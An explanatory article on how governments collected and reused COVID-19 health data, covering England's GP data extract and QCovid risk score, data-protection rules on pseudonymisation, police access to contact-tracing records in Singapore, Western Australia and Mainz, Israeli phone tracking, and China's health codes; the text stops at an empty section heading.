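# Government COVID-19 health data: reuse, surveillance, leaks and AI training

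## What governments collected during COVID-19 and how it was processed

Government COVID-19 health data are the records that public authorities gathered, or ordered others to hand over, to track and contain the disease. They range from laboratory test results and family-doctor records to logs of which phones had been near one another. Clinics, laboratories, phone companies and border posts held much of this material before the pandemic. In 2020 governments quickly brought it together, often under emergency orders, and mostly told the public that it would be used only for the pandemic response. Some of it leaked, and some later reached police forces, systems that restricted movement, and AI developers.

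### The kinds of data and who held them

Many countries quickly adopted digital tools to track COVID-19. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance* (Comer, Donelle and colleagues, 2024), a review of 226 publications from the pandemic's first year, counted 90 countries and regions that used them. The most common use was contact tracing, which means finding and warning people who had been near an infected person. Authorities also used the tools to guide policy, plan health care and check whether people were following the rules.

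| Data | Who held them | Where they sat |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and vaccination records | Public health agencies and health services | Central databases |
| Family-doctor and hospital records | Clinics and hospitals, with copies at national bodies in some countries | Local systems, plus central copies |
| Bluetooth proximity logs | The phone's owner; in some countries also the health authority, after a positive test | On the phone, with upload to a central server in some designs |
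| Venue check-ins | Health authorities, app companies or the venues | Central server or phone, depending on the app |
| Phone location | Network operators, app providers and the agencies that obtained the data from them | Mostly company or government servers |
| Quarantine and border data | Border, health and police authorities | Mostly central databases |

Authorities collected the newer kinds of data to identify close contacts of infected people, monitor people they had told to stay at home, register visitors before they entered a venue, and map where infected people had travelled, according to *COVID-19 Responses* (2021), a compendium from Singapore Management University's Centre for AI & Data Governance.

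Contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which phones had been near each other. Each phone broadcast changing codes and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. In a centralised design, when someone tested positive, their phone sent its log to the health authority's server, which worked out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the log stayed on the phone, which did the matching itself. Police or hackers who later wanted the contact history could look in one place under the centralised design, but had to get hold of individual phones under the decentralised one.

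Governments could often get location data without an app, because mobile networks record which masts a phone connects to. Comer and colleagues name Israel, India, the Czech Republic, China, South Korea, Argentina, Bahrain, Kuwait and Norway among the countries where authorities tracked phones to trace contacts or enforce quarantine. *The Dangers of Expansive Public Health Surveillance* (Tschider, 2022), citing a book by the surveillance scholar David Lyon, reports that Ghana set up a central register matching phone numbers to identities and that Mexico made people scan QR codes for contact tracing. COVID-19 apps often asked for more access than they seemed to need. In a survey of 50 apps cited by Comer and colleagues, 30 required access to such things as contacts, photographs, location or call information, and only 16 told users that their data would be anonymous, encrypted or secured.

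Governments had always had more direct access to health records, especially in countries with a national health service. In England, the central collector was NHS Digital, the health service's national data body, which has since become part of NHS England. The *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, the privacy campaign group medConfidential's copy of the official list of data releases, includes separate COVID-19 datasets for laboratory results, swab tests taken outside hospital, hospital admissions, intensive care and hospital prescribing.

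That list also includes GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR), an extract of coded entries from the records of England's family doctors, known as general practitioners (GPs). NHS Digital collected it through a system normally used to gather data for paying GPs. UKAuthority's *GP extraction service begins to collect data on coronavirus* reported that the extract included each patient's NHS number, address, postcode, ethnicity and date of birth, alongside codes for diagnoses, medicines, treatments and vaccinations. According to the BHF Data Science Centre, a British health-data research centre, it covers 98% of practices in England and patients alive on or after 1 November 2019. About 36,000 clinical codes counted as relevant.

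GDPPR is a single table with 23 variables, according to *Understanding the GDPPR dataset*, a guide from the research data service UK LLC. Each row records one code for one patient on one date, so a single appointment can produce many rows. In date order, a patient's rows form a medical history. This makes the table valuable to researchers, but it also means that removing the patient's name protects them less than one might expect.

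### Why governments often did not ask for consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU prohibit processing health data unless an exception applies. Exceptions include consent and the public interest in public health, including serious cross-border threats. Tschider writes that many governments relied on the public interest to process identifiable health data without asking the individual. Tschider also doubts that consent would have protected people much, because technology companies offered their services on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, few people refuse a possibly life-saving service because of what might happen to their data later, and some countries made the tools compulsory.

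In England, regulations from 2002 allow the Health Secretary to order the use of confidential patient information for purposes such as controlling infection. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* required organisations to process such information for COVID-19 purposes, which included sharing it with others. NHS Digital received its own notice in March 2020. Ministers extended it several times before it expired on 30 June 2022, according to NHS Digital's *Control of patient information (COPI) notice*.

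GDPPR rested on a separate legal instrument, the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, and on a statutory power to demand data from GP practices. The demand went out on 15 May 2020 as an invitation. In *Covid-19 mandatory data collection*, Londonwide LMCs, which represents London's GPs, warned its members that they were legally required to accept. NHS England's *Guide for analysts and users of the data* explains that NHS Digital nevertheless took data only from practices that had accepted. Patients were not a party to this exchange between the state and the practice.

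### Secondary use, function creep and purpose limitation

Where a government skips consent, much of the patient's protection lies in the rules on what may happen to the data afterwards.

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. It is common and often harmless. GDPPR was a secondary use from its first day, because doctors had written the entries to treat their patients.

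Function creep differs from ordinary secondary use in that a system or dataset is gradually extended to purposes its users were not told about. New legal directions in 2026 allow NHS England to use the GDPPR collection, a pandemic dataset, to supply approved research studies with data on their own participants, according to NHS England's *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research*. This is ordinary secondary use, because the new purpose was published and has a legal basis. Comer and colleagues found a different worry in the literature, that private firms had built most of the surveillance tools and might sell data meant for public health. Several of the reviewed writers noted that health data rules in Canada and the United States generally bind the state and do not necessarily extend to private companies.

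Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation which collected personal data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out in ICO's *Pseudonymisation* when a new purpose is lawful: it must be compatible with the original one, or the person must specifically consent, or a clear legal provision must require or allow the new use in the public interest. To judge compatibility, an organisation has to weigh

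- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the original collection, including what the person would reasonably expect
- the sensitivity of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Purpose limitation automatically treats scientific research, archiving and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, so it is looser than many of the promises governments made. A ministry that said it would use data "only for COVID-19" promised more than the rule requires. Unless the ministry had put that promise into law, a later government could pass a law authorising a new use.

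### Pseudonymised and anonymised data

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so it covers a record without a name only if the record still counts as personal. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces names and identifying numbers, but each person's events stay linked together. Anonymised data are data from which nobody can reasonably identify an individual, and data protection law does not apply to them. Officials and companies often use the looser term "de-identified" for data without direct identifiers, which may or may not be anonymous.

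The ICO's current guidance dates from 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The ICO is reviewing it in light of a data act that became law that June. The guidance describes pseudonymisation as splitting a dataset into two, the coded records and the additional information, or key, that links the codes back to people. Whoever holds the key still holds personal data, however securely the key is stored, but an organisation that receives only the coded records may hold anonymous information.

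The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* treats data as identifiable if the holder, or anyone else who might gain access, has means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone, given the cost, time and available technology. A purely theoretical possibility does not count. The regulator looks for two warning signs, singling out (isolating one person's records from the rest) and linkability (joining records about the same person from different places).

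The ICO gives the example of a table of six COVID-19 patients that shows only age band and hospital area. If the table covers the first week of admissions in part of South London, a row reading "20–29, Lambeth" may be enough to identify a patient, because young patients were rare then and a news report about one of them could supply the name. The ICO adds that a row that can be picked out is personal data only if outside information leads to the person or there is some way of acting on that person in particular. Data that are anonymous today may become personal when a new technique or public source appears. A GDPPR history contains many dated codes, so it offers far more to match against outside information than a table with two columns.

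The EU's highest court took up the same question in a case about a failed bank. After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision in 2023.

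On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the lower court's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* and sent the case back. According to the court's press summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anybody, the data may fall outside data protection law for that recipient. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises at collection, so the court judged it from the position of the SRB, which could identify the commenters, regardless of whether Deloitte could.

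The judges were applying the regulation that governs EU institutions, which is similar to the GDPR, and their ruling does not bind British courts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, has since applied the ruling to the GDPR in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for consultation in July. In one example that closely fits pandemic records, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them and never returns them. Whether the institute holds personal data then depends on whether it can identify the patients. If the institute were instead a contractor working on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify them would decide the matter, and the records would remain personal data in the contractor's hands.

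Data protection law can therefore cover a coded file for one holder but not for another. A health ministry that keeps the key must still respect purpose limitation and tell people where their data go. An outside developer that receives a coded copy for its own purposes has an interest in showing that it cannot identify anyone. That is a factual claim, and it is not easy to prove for health records, since the EDPB notes that re-identification generally succeeds more often when data describe people individually, with many attributes and in fine detail.

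EU legislators are still debating the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in its Digital Omnibus package, and the EDPS objected that the change would narrow it significantly. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and none of these changes is law.

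### A worked case: the QCovid risk score

Governments also ran the data through automated systems that sorted people. Some were crude or oversold. The Singapore compendium mentions camera companies that boasted that their AI could pick out passers-by with a slight fever and recognise their faces behind masks. England's QCovid model was more careful, and its operators documented it well enough to trace one person's data from their record to the letter they were sent.

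Early in the pandemic the health service drew up a Shielded Patient List of people at the highest risk, whom the government advised to stay at home as far as possible. The health service based the list mainly on particular medical conditions, so it could miss people who had several moderate risks but none of those conditions. In 2020 the Chief Medical Officer for England commissioned a model to close that gap. Researchers led by the University of Oxford built the model, QCovid, on data from the first wave. It is a conventional statistical formula that estimates a person's chance of catching the virus and then going to hospital or dying.

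NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* explains that the assessment drew on seven national datasets, though journalists and officials have sometimes described it as a scoring of GP records. From these datasets NHS Digital took age, sex registered at birth, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI) and many conditions and treatments, such as diabetes, sickle cell disease, organ transplants, recent chemotherapy and repeated courses of steroid tablets. It also used postcode as an indicator of deprivation, as ITV News' *New shielding criteria* (2021) reported. NHS Digital left out people under 19 or over 100, people already on the shielding list, and people whom a doctor had individually assessed as at low or moderate risk.

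Many records had gaps, and NHS Digital filled them with assumptions that leaned towards caution. It gave patients with no recorded ethnicity the value of the highest-risk ethnic group. It replaced a missing BMI with 31, which is in the obese range, and a missing postcode with the national average for deprivation. NHS Digital acknowledged that this would overestimate some people's risk.

The model estimated each person's absolute risk, which is the chance of catching COVID-19 and dying of it, and their relative risk, which compares that chance with the chance for someone of the same age and sex who has no other risk factors. The Chief Medical Officer and senior clinicians set the thresholds at an absolute risk of 0.5% (5 in 1,000) and a relative risk of 10. They based these thresholds on the Oxford research, in which most of the people who died would have had scores in roughly the top 2% of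 the population.

The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2021) reported on 17 February that an extra 1.7 million people would join the list. By 22 February NHS Digital had added just over 1.5 million, according to the GPs' magazine Pulse. About 683,000 of them were over 70, and 275,000 were under 40, including about 72,000 aged 18 to 29. The relative measure probably accounts for many of the youngest, since few people in their twenties have an absolute risk anywhere near 5 in 1,000.

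NHS Digital added people to the list without waiting for their doctors to check. Each person received a letter explaining that an analysis of their central record had placed them at high risk. NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), the letter that prepared hospitals for the change, sets out what this meant for patients. People under 65 moved to the front of the sixth priority group for vaccination, while older people already qualified by age. The BMJ put the number of adults aged 19 to 69 who gained priority at 820,000. Everyone added could also get support for shielding. The advice to shield, which at that time ran until 31 March, was voluntary.

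Some of the letters went to the wrong people. The best-known cases were women who had had gestational diabetes, a rise in blood sugar during pregnancy that often goes away after the birth. Some of their records had a code for ordinary diabetes instead, and others had missing data, for which the cautious defaults assumed a higher risk. A woman with no other significant condition, a BMI between 16 and 41 and a recent blood sugar test below the diabetic range could ask her GP to take her off the list, and she still qualified for earlier vaccination. The GP's record showed whether the score used a default value.

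The Office for National Statistics had tested QCovid on separate data and found its performance excellent. It used Harrell's C, which measures how often, in a pair of patients, the one with the higher score fares worse. This doesn't measure how many of the February letters relied on a guessed ethnicity or weight. Because the letters led to an earlier vaccine and optional advice, erring towards sending too many was defensible. The same defaults would be much harder to defend in a system that restricted people's movements. NHS Digital closed the Shielded Patient List on 30 June 2022, the day its notice to share confidential patient information expired.

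## Police and intelligence use of contact-tracing data

Police forces did not usually need a new law to obtain pandemic records. Criminal procedure law in many countries lets officers order whoever holds a relevant record to produce it, including a health ministry. A minister's promise that data will serve only the pandemic response can bind the ministry's own staff, but the police are free to ignore it unless a statute bars them from the records. In 2021, Western Australia's police commissioner advised the state's premier, Mark McGowan, that officers may lawfully access any information unless a law expressly forbids it, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

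Detectives, like epidemiologists, want contact-tracing data because it shows who was in the same place at the same time. A bar's check-in register, for example, lists the people who were there at a given hour, with their phone numbers, and can include witnesses who never came forward.

### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore's contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, began as a phone app in March 2020, and in June the government added a small token for people to carry. Both recorded which other users had been nearby. At a news conference that June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital programme, denied any intention of using them to catch people breaking existing rules. *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports his denial.

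On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code applied to TraceTogether data. Police could therefore demand the data in investigations unrelated to COVID-19. The next day senior ministers disclosed that the police had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan told parliament that the code had not been on his mind in June. In a statement on 8 January, the government admitted that it had erred by not telling the public that the code applied (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021).

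The police had asked for the data only once, to investigate a murder in May 2020. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the speech that closed parliament's February debate, Tan (2021) said the police got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. CSIS describes the data as evidence in the murder case, which seems to conflict with Tan's account.

The government brought its bill to parliament on 1 February under an urgent procedure, and parliament passed it the next day. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, sets out the terms. Public bodies may use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, except that police may use them to investigate and prosecute seven categories of serious offence:

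- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism, including aiding and financing it
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the escapee is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping, abduction and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape.

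The restriction applies regardless of any other written law, so police can no longer use the Criminal Procedure Code to bypass it. It also covers SafeEntry, the national venue check-in system, and BluePass, a privately developed system that works with TraceTogether. An official or contractor who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Only an officer of inspector rank or above may request the data, whereas the code would have allowed a sergeant to do so, and the Criminal Investigation Department must approve the request. The government would have to return to parliament to add an offence to the list, according to Sim in *Singapore limits police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data*.

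Tan conceded that if a court tries a serious and a minor offence together, it would not be feasible to keep the data out of the minor case. The law still lets agencies use de-identified data for epidemiological research and to check whether businesses' safety measures work. Agencies must delete personal data "as soon as practicable" once the pandemic is over, but CSIS objected that it was unclear when that would be.

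The law gave police less access to contact-tracing data than they had under the general code, but it protected users less than the minister had led them to expect in June 2020. The government argued that a complete ban on police use would be against the public interest, because police must be able to use the data to bring serious offenders to justice and protect others. Tan gave the example of a terrorist attack with more to come, where contact data might identify the other plotters in time. Several members wanted police to be able to use the data for more offences, such as molestation or offences against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help in those cases too, but ranked them below the seven categories in the law and called the choice a very tough balancing act.

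Critics replied that people had joined on different terms. Teo Yi-Ling, a security researcher quoted by CSIS, said that citizens felt they had been "baited and switched". Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament, warned that fewer people would adopt and use the app. That would lead to more infections, because TraceTogether and the other digital tools had cut the average time needed to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half, according to MDDI. Migrant workers had less choice than anyone else, because the government had required them to take part since May 2020. According to CSIS, users could ask the government to delete their data from its servers only if they had never tested positive, and 47% of migrant workers had tested positive by mid-December.

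Much of the government's case rested on hypothetical crimes. When Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, asked for more examples, Tan distributed scenarios for each category. The one real request had failed, though a single request is weak evidence of how useful the data would be in other cases. Tan also explained that police would usually ask witnesses for their data before asking suspects, to avoid tipping the suspects off. The power therefore extends to people not suspected of any crime, for whom the critics' complaint was strongest.

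### SafeWA in Western Australia

Western Australia's health department, WA Health, launched its SafeWA app in November 2020. Visitors scanned a QR code at a shop, restaurant or event, and the app recorded their name, email address, phone number, and the place and time of the visit. By the end of May 2021 more than 1.9 million people had registered. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, an Associated Press investigation (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022), reports that Premier Mark McGowan had promised on Facebook that only contact tracers at the health department would see the data. The app's privacy policy, which every user had to accept, allowed disclosure to law enforcement and the courts.

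In December 2020 a gunman killed Nick Martin, the boss of a biker gang, at a drag-racing event in Perth. Police obtained the check-in records of 2,439 race-goers, with names, phone numbers and arrival times. Burke and colleagues report that detectives solved the murder by ordinary means, including footprint matching, phone tracking and a confession.

Police could obtain the data with an order from a justice of the peace under the state's Criminal Investigation Act 2006. The state's Auditor-General later counted six such orders and one informal request, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. WA Health handed over data in response to three of the seven, two in December 2020 and one in March 2021. Ministers defended the power by pointing to murder. The police were investigating a murder and a stabbing, but also a possible breach of quarantine and an assault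 that left someone with a cut lip.

The public learned that police had accessed check-in data only because the auditors had asked WA Health in March 2021 who was using it. The government then asked the police to stop, and the police refused. In mid-June ministers introduced a law to restrict check-in data to contact tracing. They mentioned two cases then, a murder and an attempted murder, but the Auditor-General later counted three disclosures. The Armidale Express' *WA police accessed contact tracing data* reported that the opposition leader, Mia Davies, called the episode a "massive breach of public trust".

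The contractor that ran the app had a process for erasing check-ins after 28 days, which offered some protection because police could only obtain records that still existed. However, WA Health could indefinitely keep records linked to a confirmed case or close contact. The Auditor-General also found that the department did not monitor its access logs for inappropriate use, so any unauthorised access would have been hard to detect.

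Police in Queensland and Victoria sought check-in data too, and legislators in both states have since tightened the rules.

### The Luca app in Mainz

From November 2020, Germany's Infection Protection Act allowed the authorities to use guests' contact details only for tracing infections. Police and prosecutors in Mainz, in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, obtained such details despite this restriction. Singapore and Western Australia passed similar laws only after police had accessed contact-tracing data.

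On the night of 29–30 November 2021, a 39-year-old man fell outside a pub in Mainz, Germany, and suffered fatal head injuries. Bars and restaurants at the time had to record who visited them, on paper or through an app such as Luca. Luca, a private app, logged each guest's full name, address, phone number and length of stay. The police wanted witnesses, so with the prosecutors' agreement they asked the local health office for the pub's Luca list. The health office got the list from the app's operator and gave it to the police.

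The reported number of people affected changed during the inquiry. In January 2022, the state's data protection commissioner put it at 21 in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). The commissioner's later annual report, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), counts 48 people on the Luca list, some of whom the police contacted, and a further 21 paper forms that officers collected from the pub, which may explain the first figure.

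The Local reported that the authorities at first admitted acting unlawfully and that the prosecutors apologised to the people affected. The commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, found that they had broken an express ban and lodged a formal objection with the state justice ministry. He worried that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or disregarded it.

The prosecution service then changed its position. In March 2022 the state's justice minister, Herbert Mertin, told a parliamentary committee that the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz had judged the access lawful. The office also judged police use of paper guest lists lawful in three other investigations, into two attempted killings in Trier and a gang theft in Neuwied. According to the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), it reasoned that these were serious offences and that the state's interest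 in solving them outweighed the guests' interest in data protection. It did not extend this reasoning to a case in which police had used a contact form to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress. Prosecutors had already dropped that case because they considered the data unusable.

The commissioner's reading seems better. The Act permitted only one use of the data, however serious the crime, and the Code of Criminal Procedure gives way to bans of that kind. Mertin told the committee that the decision in each case was up to the courts. The argument soon stopped mattering much in practice, because the state stopped requiring bars and restaurants to record guests in February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca.

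The statutory ban gave the regulator a clear ground for calling the access in Mainz unlawful but did not prevent it, because the health office could still hand over a spreadsheet on request, and did. Under a decentralised design, the health office would have had no such spreadsheet.

### Intelligence agencies in Australia

Police requests leave records that an auditor or regulator can check, but intelligence agencies operate in secret, so outsiders mostly depend on oversight bodies for information about the agencies' work.

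Australia's national app, COVIDSafe, had its own statute, which limited use of the data to contact tracing. Intelligence agencies still collected some of it incidentally while lawfully collecting other data, according to *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (Falk, 2020), the privacy commissioner's first report on the app. The finding came from the Inspector-General who oversees six of the country's intelligence agencies. A spokesperson for the Inspector-General gave the execution of warrants as one way this could happen, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. For instance, an officer who copies a suspect's phone would probably copy the app's log too.

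The statute permitted incidental collection, and the Inspector-General found no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data. Falk did not say how many people were involved. The Inspector-General reached the same conclusion for the six months to May 2022, according to the *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* from the privacy commissioner's office (OAIC). Burke and colleagues call the episode a breach, which is too strong because the law allowed the collection and nobody is known to have exploited the data. A new government cancelled the app in August 2022, by which time the app had found only two infected people whom contact tracers would otherwise have missed.

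### Israel's security service

Before the pandemic, Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, had a system for tracking mobile phones, which it had used to monitor militants in the Palestinian territories. In March 2020 the government ordered Shin Bet to use the system to trace COVID-19 contacts. It compared an infected person's movements with the locations of other phones to find out who had been close by, so it could trace anyone who carried a phone.

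The Supreme Court soon blocked the programme because no legislation authorised it. Tracking stopped in June. In July, with infections rising again, parliament passed a law that allowed tracking where investigators could not otherwise complete their work. CTV News' *Israeli court limits use of spy agency to track virus cases* reported that the measure was initially meant to last three weeks but was repeatedly extended.

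Civil rights groups went back to court, and on 1 March 2021 six of the seven judges ruled that the government could no longer give the service unlimited authority to collect location data, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva. From 14 March the service could track only patients who refused to cooperate with contact tracers. Ynet reported that the judges called the tracking a "serious, exceptional and draconian violation" of privacy and of democratic life. They thought its long duration made it worse, because a measure in use for most of a year was no longer a short-term exception. *Tracking Citizens* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) explains that the judges left the law in place but required the government to set clear criteria for using it. Parliament ended the tracking altogether later in March, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli High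 Court Orders Gov’t to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (2021).

The ruling concerned the tool's use against the virus. In May 2021, during violent clashes around the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, Shin Bet used the same technology to text people it suspected of taking part. The message accused them of violence at the mosque and warned that the service would hold them accountable. Burke and colleagues spoke to one recipient, Majd Ramlawi, then 19, who received the message while serving coffee nearby and denied any part in the unrest. Gil Gan-Mor, a lawyer at the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, estimated that hundreds of Arabs in Jerusalem had received it.

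After the association sued, Shin Bet defended the texts in a court filing as an urgent security measure aimed at people under credible suspicion, but said it had learned lessons. In February 2022 the attorney general upheld the continued use of the technology and accepted that a small number of messages had gone to the wrong people. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the matter in December 2022.

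The texts are weaker evidence of reuse than the Perth check-ins. Burke and colleagues show that Shin Bet used the same tool for both purposes, but not that it drew on location data gathered for contact tracing. The service could already follow phones before 2020, but the pandemic may have made Israelis more used to the idea that it could.

### The Associated Press investigation

The Australian and Israeli cases were part of a larger investigation that Burke and colleagues published in December 2022, after more than a year of interviewing people and reviewing thousands of documents. They concluded that authorities in several countries had used pandemic technology and data against activists and ordinary people, and had in some cases shared data with spy agencies. Their Chinese examples include the red health codes that stopped bank customers from protesting in Zhengzhou.

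In the Indian city of Hyderabad, police photographed people who were not wearing masks, using tablets that could check faces against a database of criminals. S. Q. Masood, an activist whom officers photographed in a mainly Muslim market, sued to find out what had happened to his picture. The police replied that they had not run it against any database and that they used facial recognition only when investigating crimes. But in two interviews with the reporters, local officers demonstrated how their systems match faces, and one said that patrols could scan anybody they found suspicious. Hyderabad's police were collecting new data under cover of a health rule, and had made no earlier promise about those data.

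In the United States, the reporters cited documents, obtained by the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, that show federal officials considering whether to combine identifiable patient data, including mental health and substance use records, from places such as shelters and jails. A spokesman said that the platform now run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses no individual-level information of this kind. The reporters also found that in 2021 the CDC bought location data from at least 20 million devices from a broker called Cuebiq. The agency described the data as aggregated and anonymous, although the contract provided for a device identifier, which normally points to a single phone. Neither example involves police using the records, so both are better read as evidence of what officials were willing to collect.

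Police access to data people gave for contact tracing is best documented in Singapore, Western Australia and Rhineland-Palatinate. GISWatch's *Tech, data and the pandemic*, an overview by the campaign group Privacy International, also names Singapore, Australia and Germany.

### Effects on trust and app use

Critics in all three places predicted that police access would discourage people from taking part. There is little evidence for this. CSIS cites a November 2020 survey in which 68% of Singaporeans had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. The survey predates the disclosure of police access, so it does not measure how many people lost that confidence afterwards.

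TraceTogether take-up did not visibly fall. CSIS put it at nearly 80% of residents, and MDDI at more than 80% of the population on 1 February 2021, four weeks after Tan's statement. But the government was about to require TraceTogether for entry to workplaces, schools and other public venues, so people had a strong reason to keep the app or token whatever they thought of police access. The count also includes everyone who had ever downloaded the app or collected a token, so it would not fall if people stopped using them. SafeWA's 1.9 million registrations predate the June 2021 disclosure and come from a period when venues had to register their visitors.

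After the Mainz case, some German politicians called on people to delete Luca and urged the states not to renew their contracts with its operator (dpa, 2022). Others feared that the case would help protest groups that opposed every pandemic restriction, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Rhineland-Palatinate did cancel its contract, but by then it had also stopped requiring guest lists, so the app had lost its main purpose there.

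A better test would compare how often people checked in or carried the token before and after a disclosure, in a place where participation was voluntary. Singapore and Western Australia had the logs but had made participation close to compulsory. COVIDSafe was voluntary by law, but any drop in its use after a disclosure would be hard to separate from the effect of the app's poor record at finding cases.

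## Health codes and automated limits on movement

China's health code system used pandemic data to determine directly where a person could go. Each user had a green, yellow or red QR code, and guards at stations, shops and housing compounds used the colour to decide whom to admit. In Singapore, Perth and Mainz, police had to request pandemic data before they could use them.

Shenzhen and Hangzhou launched the first health codes in early February 2020. Hangzhou's government built its version in four days with technology from the e-commerce company Alibaba, according to *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (Zhang, 2022). All 31 provincial governments adopted codes within 39 days, and by December 2021 the apps had more than 900 million users. Most cities ran their own codes inside WeChat and Alipay, the apps that most Chinese people use for messages and payments, and there was never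 a single national code. From late 2020 the central government urged local authorities to recognise one another's codes.

### The data behind the colour

To register, people gave their name, identity number and phone number, and answered questions about symptoms, recent travel and contact with infected people. The authorities then checked the answers against other records. Zhang lists 13 kinds of data that might go into a code, including test results, visits to fever clinics, train and flight details, border records, and neighbourhood committees' notes on residents' travel. The three state-owned phone companies supplied locations.

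Hangzhou's system could also query a database of "key populations", a group that the published specifications did not define, and another of credit information, which has no obvious bearing on infection. Permission to query these databases does not prove that anyone did. TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) found that the national standards let each locality choose among the possible data sources. Accounts differ on whether the codes used payment records. The standards did not list them, but the economist Kairong Xiao, whose study of the code's effects is discussed below, describes the app as using transaction records.

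Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangxi province required a face scan for their health codes. Zhang argues that this broke China's rule against collecting more data than necessary, since Hangzhou and Wuhan ran their codes without one. In October 2021, 15 of the local apps still had no privacy notice.

### How the rules assigned a colour

In the first version of Hangzhou's health code, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant 14. Local authorities wrote their own criteria and changed them often. One full set is preserved in the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市新冠肺炎疫情防控健康码管理与服务暂行办法* (2021), interim rules for managing the city's code.

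| Colour | Who received it in Chongqing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Confirmed, suspected and asymptomatic cases; recovered patients still in isolation; close contacts, and contacts of close contacts, during quarantine; people who needed isolation "for other reasons" | No going out |
| Yellow | People with fever or breathing symptoms and a possible exposure; arrivals from medium- and high-risk areas; people exposed to a positive case or a contaminated place; others whom investigators judged a risk | Restricted movement |
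| Green | Everyone else, automatically | No restriction from the code |

A hypothetical example shows how these rules worked. Lin lives in Chongqing and comes home by train from a work trip to another province. She feels well and her code is green. The next morning, officials reclassify the district where she stayed as medium risk, and the system matches her travel record to the new list and turns her code yellow. She finds out when she shows it at her office. The guards must keep her there and report her to her neighbourhood committee, which checks why her code is yellow and where she has been recently before deciding what she may do. She can get a test at the one clinic in her district set aside for people with yellow codes. If she needs ordinary medical care, she must first show a negative test from the past 24 hours.

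Two days later, contact tracers find that a man in her carriage was infected, and they list Lin as a close contact. Her code turns red and she may not go out at all. When her quarantine ends, she no longer fits any red or yellow category, so the system turns her code green again. Chongqing's rules set no number of days. In Fujian province, according to Su, a local reporter, a close contact spent 14 days on red and seven on yellow, and then needed a negative test.

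People could have their movement restricted without being ill, because the colour of a health code was an estimate of risk and officials deliberately erred towards caution. Fujian's authorities said in March 2022 that they were assigning colours first and correcting mistakes afterwards, to get ahead of the fast-spreading Omicron variant. Zhang Hongpeng (2022), reporting for a provincial newspaper, found that some residents had lost their green codes because they were officially registered in a risk area, although they had not been there in the previous two weeks.

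Shanghai gave a yellow code to people who missed its mass testing, according to the municipal government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022). The rule had a medical rationale, because an untested person might be infected, but it also used the colour to penalise people for disobeying an instruction.

### What happened at the checkpoints

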